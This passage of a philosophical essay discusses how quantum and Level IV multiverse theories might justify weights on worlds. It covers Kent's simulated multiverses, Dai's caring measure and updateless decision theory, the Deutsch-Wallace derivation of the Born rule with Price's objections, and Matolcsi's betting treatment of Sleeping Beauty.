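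Mathematics gives better reasons for choosing the exponent 2. A commenter on the post pointed out that the sum of the squared amplitudes stays the same as a wave function changes, while sums of other powers generally don't. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *I'm still mystified by the Born rule*, observed that 2 is the only exponent for which the total doesn't depend on how the state is divided up. For example, a state with amplitudes 1 and 0 on one pair of axes has amplitudes of about 0.71 and 0.71 on a pair turned by 45 degrees. The squares add up to 1 on both pairs, but the sum of the amplitudes themselves changes from 1 to about 1.41, and the sum of their cubes changes from 1 to about 0.71.

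These reasons don't depend on evolution or on anyone's preferences. If some power of the amplitudes determines what people should expect, they show which power it is, but they leave open whether any does. A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* considers the related idea that other probability rules would produce fewer minds, and finds it plausible at first but unsatisfying. Counting minds across branches again requires knowing how much weight to give each branch.

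### Kent's parallel case

Our evolutionary history seems to fit the statistics of the Born rule. If quantum events happen at random and each has only one outcome, that isn't surprising, since an untypical history would have been very unlikely. On the many-worlds reading, however, untypical histories also happen, including branches in which radioactive atoms in our ancestors' bodies decayed ten times as often as the rule predicts. In *One world versus many*, Kent (2009) argues that no known version of the many-worlds view explains why our own history is typical without adding special assumptions. Supporters can reply that the untypical branches have very little Born weight, but Kent asks why that weight should have anything to do with what observers find.

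He separates this question from the details of quantum mechanics by inventing simpler multiverses. In each, advanced beings simulate a universe containing a machine with a red button. Whenever someone presses the button, the simulators delete that universe and create successors that are identical except for a new digit, 0 or 1, on the machine's tape. In the first multiverse, each press creates one successor with 0 and one with 1, and there is no fact about how much either counts. After 20 presses there are 2^20 (1,048,576) universes, one for each possible sequence.

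The two outcomes have no weights, but the inhabitants believe they do and try to learn them from the tape. Those who have seen 18 zeros in 20 presses conclude that 0 has a weight of about 0.9. They know that other people have seen other sequences, but by their own estimate those people's universes have very little weight. People who have seen 18 ones reason the same way and conclude that 1 has a weight of about 0.9. Everyone finds their theory confirmed by the sequence they have seen.

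Evolution would produce the same result. Suppose that someone presses the button once in every generation, and food then appears on the left bank of a river if the digit is 0 and on the right bank if it is 1. In 211 of the universes, at least 18 of the 20 digits are zeros, and the animals that wait on the left survive. In another 211, at least 18 are ones, and the animals that wait on the right survive. In both groups, natural selection has matched the animals' habits to their world, as the evolutionary argument implies. But the next press gives each of these universes one successor with food on the left and one with food on the right, so the animals' fit with their past doesn't make the next digit any more likely to continue the pattern.

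In Kent's second multiverse, the simulators write a number in the sky of each successor. The numbers add up to 1 and satisfy all the rules for weights, but they are only decoration. If Born weights were like this, saying that creatures who follow the Born rule leave the most descendants "by weight" would mean ranking creatures by decorative numbers.

Two further cases show what would make a weight matter. In one, the simulators create three successors with 0 and one with 1 at each press. After many presses, most of the simulated universes have close to 75 per cent zeros on their tapes. If you are equally likely to be in any of them, you should expect to see about that proportion. In the other case, they create one successor of each kind but make every feeling three times as intense after a 0. This gives a reason to care three times as much about what happens to people after a 0. But most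 tapes will have about as many ones as zeros, so people can't use these weights to work out what to expect.

Kent calls a weight of the second kind a caring measure. Explaining what observers see requires what he calls an explanatory counting measure, which gives a reason to think we are more likely to find ourselves in some branches than in others. Evolutionary success could at most explain why creatures act as if certain futures matter more, without showing that those futures are more likely to be theirs.

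Kent also finds circular reasoning in Wallace's many-worlds account, and credits the physicist Wojciech Zurek with noticing it. Wallace looks in the wave function for parts that behave almost like ordinary objects, then argues that rational beings made of such objects should use the Born rule when they make decisions. But physicists already use the Born rule to identify those parts, because behaving "almost like ordinary objects" means following the familiar laws with a probability close to 1. The argument therefore partly assumes the rule it is meant to derive. The defender in the LessWrong debate likewise needed the measure to be in place before there could be evolved creatures whose expectations matched it.

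*Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* (Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud, 2011), a reply to Kent, argues that his worries apply equally to theories with a single world. Kent admits that it is hard to say what it means for the universe to have had a probability of 0.00038 of turning out as it did. He proposes replacing probability with the hypothesis that our experimental data cannot be described much more briefly. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud think this substitute has serious conceptual problems of its own.

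If they are right, supporters of many worlds are no worse off than other physicists. But that would not help someone who wants to explain order at Level IV by evolution. Quantum theory gives each branch a number, though people can argue about whether it has any significance, while separate mathematical structures come with no such number for an evolutionary account to start from.

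## Treating probability as a measure of what one cares about

If nothing about the structures supplies the weights, perhaps the person making a choice does, by caring about some outcomes more than others. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, moved towards this view when he gave up UDASSA.

### Four readings of probability

Dai later compared this view with its rivals in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* He treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds, each with its whole history, and asks what the weights mean.

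| What is real | Meaning of a world's weight | Dai's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| One world | How strongly you believe it is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and most possible worlds are lifeless |
| All worlds | How strongly you believe you are in it | You have no reason to favour any world before observing anything, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All worlds, to different degrees | How real it is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
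| All worlds | How much you care about it | It seems arbitrary which worlds you care about |

Weights assigned before any observation should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For example, algorithmic probability depends on the choice of a universal computer, and an outsider could infer that choice from the weights. Someone might object that we are never totally ignorant, because evolution has built information about the world into our genes. Dai answers that if evolution works roughly like a reasoner learning from evidence, it also needed weights to start from.

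He leans towards the last reading because arbitrariness is least of a problem for it. People may care about some things more than others without having to prove they are right to do so. But he concedes that this reading may only add another hard problem to the existing ones about values.

The word "care" is easy to misread because it can refer to either weight or value. A world's weight is how much it counts in your decisions, and its value is how good or bad things are there. A commenter objected that someone who cares about living until tomorrow does not give zero weight to dying, since they would then be willing to step in front of a bus. This is correct, because although being killed by a bus has a very low value, that gives you a reason to avoid it only if the worlds in which it happens have some weight.

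### Choosing a policy without updating

Dai's updateless decision theory uses weights of this kind. An ordinary reasoner rules out the worlds that conflict with what they see and picks the best action for those that remain. An updateless agent keeps every world at its original weight and chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The best policy π is the one that gives the largest value of

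Σ w(s) · V(s, π)

Here w(s) is the weight of structure s, V(s, π) is how good things are in s if the agent follows π, and the sum runs over all structures.

This rule gives Dai's answer to the mad scientist who asks whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. A policy of answering "no" scores 0.9 and a policy of answering "yes" scores 0.1, however many duplicates the scientist makes.

For an updateless agent, the choice of policy can make a difference even if all structures exist, including ones in which it takes a bet and ones in which it refuses. The agent treats its decision as the result of a calculation that the laws of many structures carry out. What happens in those structures depends on the result, much as the displays of a million pocket calculators depend on what 7 × 8 is. Structures in which the agent's body does something else also exist, but they add the same amount to the sum whatever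 the agent decides.

### The teacup bet

Suppose that in structure A the laws hold and the teacup on the table is still there in a second. Structure B matches A up to now, but then the cup turns into a pheasant. In both, someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the cup stays a cup and loses $1 million if it doesn't. If a dollar has a value of 1 in either structure, accepting the bet adds

w(A) × 1 − w(B) × 1,000,000

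to the sum, and refusing adds nothing. You should accept if A has more than a million times the weight of B. If weight halves with each extra bit of description, B needs to be only 20 bits longer than A for this. On the earlier estimate, all the exceptions that could occur in the next second have a combined weight of about 10^(−17) of the lawful future's. The possible loss then takes only about a thousand-millionth of a cent off the value of the bet.

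An ordinary believer in order accepts the bet too. They rule out the structures that don't match their evidence, then rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. Rescaling doesn't change which option is better. The updateless agent keeps the other structures in its sum, but its choice about the bet doesn't affect them, so they add the same amount to both options. The two therefore make the same choice whenever an action affects only structures that match the evidence. This is why Dai could offer to bet a large sum against the pheasant without calling it improbable. The two can choose differently when duplicates are involved, or when someone elsewhere has predicted what the agent would do.

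The formula also deals with a puzzle that a commenter raised on Dai's post. An altruist who sees a coin land tails still cares about people in the worlds where it landed heads, yet surely should be certain that it landed tails here. The commenter suggested that a probability must reflect influence as well as care. In the updateless sum, the heads worlds keep their full weight, but nothing the altruist does after seeing tails affects them.

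### Trading weight against value

The formula uses only the product of weight and value, so two people can disagree about both and still make all the same choices:

| | Weight of A | Value of $1 in A | Product for A | Weight of B | Value of $1 in B | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Ann seems to think that a lawless future is unlikely. Ben seems to think it just as likely as a lawful one, but has little use for money in it. They accept and refuse the same bets. In general, multiplying a structure's weight by a positive number and dividing the value of everything in that structure by the same number doesn't change any choice.

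A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage doesn't rule this out. The philosopher Price (2008) explains in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that, according to the theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions has a single set of probabilities. But Savage's theory assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world in which the agent receives it. Ben's values don't fit this assumption, and neither does the value of money in ordinary life. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi gives the example of choosing between a dollar if there is no hyperinflation and ten dollars if there is. Choosing the single dollar doesn't show that you think hyperinflation is unlikely, because ten dollars would buy very little under hyperinflation.

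Someone's bets therefore can't show whether they expect order or only care more about ordered worlds, which fits Adlam's view that bets on pure self-location reflect a person's goals. Treating probability as a measure of caring appeals to believers in Level IV because they no longer have to find the one correct measure over structures. They can even give weight to structures that no program can compute. But the sums still have to be finite, so they can't care equally about infinitely many structures if their actions affect all of them.

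### Why care about ordered worlds?

Another commenter asked why anyone free to choose their weights should favour simple worlds, where many terrible things can happen to them. There are infinitely many worlds in which everything goes as they wish, and others in which success depends on how much of their skin is covered in red paint. The commenter called a preference for the pleasant worlds a "wishful-thinking" prior.

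A defender of Dai's view replied that people don't choose what they care about for comfort, just as they don't decide to value everything infinitely. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, and you still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, then you seem to care more about simple worlds already. The commenter agreed this was a good point. It shows that most people act as if ordered worlds have most of the weight, but it doesn't explain why.

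When a critic pressed Dai on this in 2010, he suggested, among other possibilities, that the answer might involve something like objective morality, or that our preferences might be arbitrary. Another commenter proposed evolution as the explanation, but that is circular because it already assumes that lawful futures have most of the weight.

Objective morality would help only if people in lawful structures objectively mattered more, and most moral theories suggest that they don't. The people in structure B are as real as those in A and can suffer as much. Describing their world takes more bits, but it is hard to see why that would make their pain matter less. An agent who counted everyone equally would have reason to protect the people in B as well.

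If the preference is arbitrary, there is nothing to explain, but nobody can be mistaken either. Suppose a person cares only about futures with pheasants and bets their savings on a pheasant appearing. They will be ruined in A and rich in B, but by their own standards they chose well.

### Caring and seeing

None of these answers explains why we see order. Suppose a drug made you stop caring about lawful futures. On Dai's reading, your weights would change and you would start betting on pheasants, but hardly anyone thinks you would see more pheasants. The commenter who asked about wishful thinking had tried it when younger and found that it didn't work. Kent's example of a simulated universe with more intense feelings after a 0 also separates how much one cares about an outcome from how likely one is to see it.

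A defender can reply that there is nothing more to ask. People in A see a cup and people in B see a pheasant. If you ask why you see a cup, the answer is that you are in A, just as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. Expecting something to happen next may be only a way of preparing for it. Matolcsi thinks that anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, which is a bet that the time will be useful. Being surprised means finding yourself in a situation you hadn't planned for. An agent that cares mostly about lawful structures would then plan for cups and be surprised by pheasants, just like someone who believes the world is orderly.

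This defence is consistent, and no observation of how people behave could refute it. It is hardest to accept when there is nothing to decide. Someone strapped to a chair, who may or may not be about to feel pain, has no use for a plan. Yet it seems they can still ask how likely the pain is, and that the answer doesn't depend on what they care about. A defender of Dai's view has to deny this. On that view, then, there is nothing to explain about stability except our preference for it.

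### Deriving quantum probabilities from rational choice

If rationality required everyone to care in the same way, the weights would not be arbitrary. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that, under the many-worlds interpretation, a rational agent must weight quantum branches by the Born rule. The philosopher David Wallace later developed the argument.

Price, in *Probability in the Everett World*, quotes a simple version of it. A particle has equal amplitudes for spin up and spin down. Game 1 pays you if the result is up, and Game 2 pays you if it is down. Afterwards, the quantum states are

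Game 1: (1/√2) × [(up, paid) + (down, unpaid)]

Game 2: (1/√2) × [(down, paid) + (up, unpaid)]

You care about the money and not about the spin, so you wouldn't mind if a machine erased every trace of the result. After that, both games lead to the same state:

(1/√2) × [(erased, paid) + (erased, unpaid)]

You have no reason to prefer one way of reaching this state to the other, so you should be indifferent between the games. That means giving equal weight to "up" and "down". The argument would fail if there were only one world, because only one result would happen and anyone who knew which one would bet on it.

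In *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper he may no longer endorse, Wallace (2005) asks what a branching world must be like for this argument to work. He first considers a world that is only a tree of branches, where the argument gives every branch of a split equal weight. This leads to a contradiction. Suppose you toss a coin and, if it lands heads, toss it again. The first toss splits the world in two, so heads gets 1/2. If the world instead splits at once into heads-heads, heads-tails and tails, heads gets 2/3. After erasure, both processes leave the same three branches, so you should bet the same way on both, but the different weights imply different bets.

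The contradiction disappears if we assign each branch a number and divide that number among the branches that grow from it. The argument then requires equal treatment only for branches with equal numbers. But Wallace asks why anyone should care about the number. If an instrument could display it on a dial, the reading would have no bearing on what you hope for or fear.

He thinks quantum mechanics avoids this problem because its branches are only approximate. As one describes them in finer detail, it gradually stops making sense to speak of branches. There is therefore no fact about how many branches there are. No single branch has a number that a dial could show, and only events such as "the spin is up" have weights.

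### Price's objections

Price imagines a Heretic who agrees that the amplitudes are equal but gives "up" a weight of 1/3 and "down" a weight of 2/3 when she makes decisions. She prefers Game 2, and the erasure doesn't change her mind, because she still thinks she is twice as likely to win in Game 2. Price concludes that the argument persuades only someone who already accepts the Born rule. A supporter of the argument can answer that the winners of the two games are exactly alike after erasure, so the Heretic must care about a difference in their pasts that has left no trace. This preference is strange but not contradictory, and treating probability as a measure of what one cares about allows strange preferences.

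In his 2008 paper, Price objects to weighting people by amplitude at all. Ordinarily, if a gamble probably won't create a victim, we discount the possible victim because we are confident that no such person will exist. On the many-worlds reading, however, the victim on a low-weight branch does exist.

Price imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his whole body, take the copy's remaining leg and attach it to him, leaving a legless twin in another ward. He would be much less willing to accept this than an operation that only risked his other leg. Learning that the twin was on a branch with very low weight wouldn't reassure him.

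Choices that affect many branches then resemble choices about how to treat a group of people. Many parents would rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than leave $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, even though the second option leaves no child worse off. A person might likewise care about fairness between branches. Wallace discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's suggestion that someone might want variety, and prefer being a physicist on some branches and a musician on others to being a physicist on all of them. People with such preferences aren't maximising a weighted sum of the value of each branch. Price sees nothing irrational in that, because he takes rationality to concern how we pursue our preferences, not what they are.

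This objection applies equally to the teacup bet. If B is real, accepting the bet wins a dollar for a person in A and costs a person in B a million. Someone who believes in order can accept with a clear conscience, because they think the person in B almost certainly doesn't exist. Someone who accepts the same bet because they care less about B has decided that a real person's ruin hardly matters.

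The philosopher David Papineau has argued that supporters of many worlds are no worse off than anyone else, because nobody can say why ordinary probabilities should guide choices either. Price disagrees, and compares probabilities to a map. People mark water in blue so that they can find it, so it is no mystery that they use the map to find water. Similarly, probabilities are for making decisions when we don't know something. If you already know that every branch will occur, they can't serve that purpose unless something else can take the place of ignorance.

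Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, ask what one could say to a person who rejects Deutsch and Wallace's standard of rationality. The usual answer is that rational people are more likely to succeed, but that assumes the likelihoods the argument is supposed to establish. Some branches contain people who always defy good advice and prosper anyway. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a character in the comedy *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what his instincts tell him. They expect similar problems wherever people use self-locating probabilities, including in cosmology. Dai avoids this objection by not promising success, but then success can't be a reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

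Evidence poses another difficulty. Suppose you toss a quantum coin, see heads and infer that tails came up on another branch. You would have predicted both results whatever weights you gave them, so Price argues that no series of tosses could correct your weights. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who proposed reading quantum weights as a caring measure, replies that people who care about their future selves in proportion to squared amplitudes should treat results as evidence in the normal way. But this assumes the caring measure, and Price asks what would make that measure the correct one. Similarly, at Level IV, seeing a lawful world can't show that you were right to care about lawful worlds.

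### Do mathematical structures have a comparable symmetry?

We can try to apply Wallace's argument to separate structures. In structure A, the teacup stays a teacup. In structure C, it turns into a pheasant for one second and then turns back, leaving no trace, even in people's memories. Game 1 pays you in A, and Game 2 pays you in C. Afterwards, either game leaves one person who has been paid and one who hasn't, in identical surroundings. If you care only about what happens afterwards, you should be indifferent between the games, so A and C must have equal weight.

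The same reasoning applies to every brief miracle that leaves no trace. Given a million of them, A would have less than a millionth of the total weight, so the symmetry would put almost all the weight on chaos. There are also infinitely many such miracles, so equal weights could not add up to 1. Caring about whole histories would avoid this result, since A and C never become the same structure. But then the games would no longer have equivalent outcomes, and there would be no symmetry to use.

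Giving the structures unequal numbers in advance, for instance by description length, raises the question about the dial again. People in C can't detect their structure's number and have no reason to care about it. Wallace's answer for quantum mechanics doesn't apply here, because mathematical structures are precisely defined and distinct.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Matolcsi argued in 2026 that for questions like these we should give up probabilities and ask only which action is best. He sees problems, such as the choice of computer, with every definition of probability based on a formal prior, so he tries defining probability by the bets a person would accept. He tests this definition with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and forgets each waking.

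If she can bet on heads at every waking, winning $2 for heads and losing $1 for tails, her average gain is

½ × 2 − ½ × (1 + 1) = 0

She breaks even at two to one, which corresponds to a probability of 1/3 for heads. If she could bet only once per toss, however often she woke, she would break even at one to one, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2.

Matolcsi then replaces money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between two offers. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads. The other gives her a piece if a random number generator, run afresh at each waking, produces a number below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she likes both offers equally. If every piece counts in full, the offers are equal when

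½ = ½ × p + ½ × 2p

which gives p = 1/3. But Beauty may think that eating the same chocolate twice, and forgetting it both times, is no better than eating it once. After tails, what matters is then the chance of getting at least one piece, which is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The offers are equal when

½ = ½ × p + ½ × (2p − p²)

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If a second piece adds half as much value as the first, p is about 0.354. Matolcsi's intuition is that the second piece adds some value, but less than the first, so his answer lies between 1/3 and 0.382.

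Beauty knows in every case that the coin is fair. Her answers differ because she values repeated experiences differently, as Ann and Ben's weights differed because they valued money differently. To avoid this, Matolcsi suggests betting on whether a happy planet appears somewhere far away, which brings the answer back to 1/3. But this doesn't work for every question. If Beauty wonders whether she is in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside or outside it.

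A commenter replies that these examples count against some definitions of probability, not against probability itself. How likely something is and which bets one should accept seem to be different, even if they often give the same number. This objection is reasonable if there is a fact about likelihood for the bets to measure. The coin toss provides one in Beauty's case, at least before she goes to sleep, but no such random process determines which mathematical structure an observer is in.

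Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday matters such as rain, assuming that the world is material and not a simulation. The teacup seems to be an everyday matter too, but this assumption doesn't exclude structure B, which can be as material as A. He also accepts that carrying an umbrella helps the versions of him who get rained on and inconveniences the others, so he needs a way to weigh infinitely many worlds against each other. In the comments, he says his next post, *Infinite ethics and UDASSA*, discusses the assumption that one's experience is a random draw from a probability distribution with a short description. That again requires weights based on description length and a choice of language for measuring that length.
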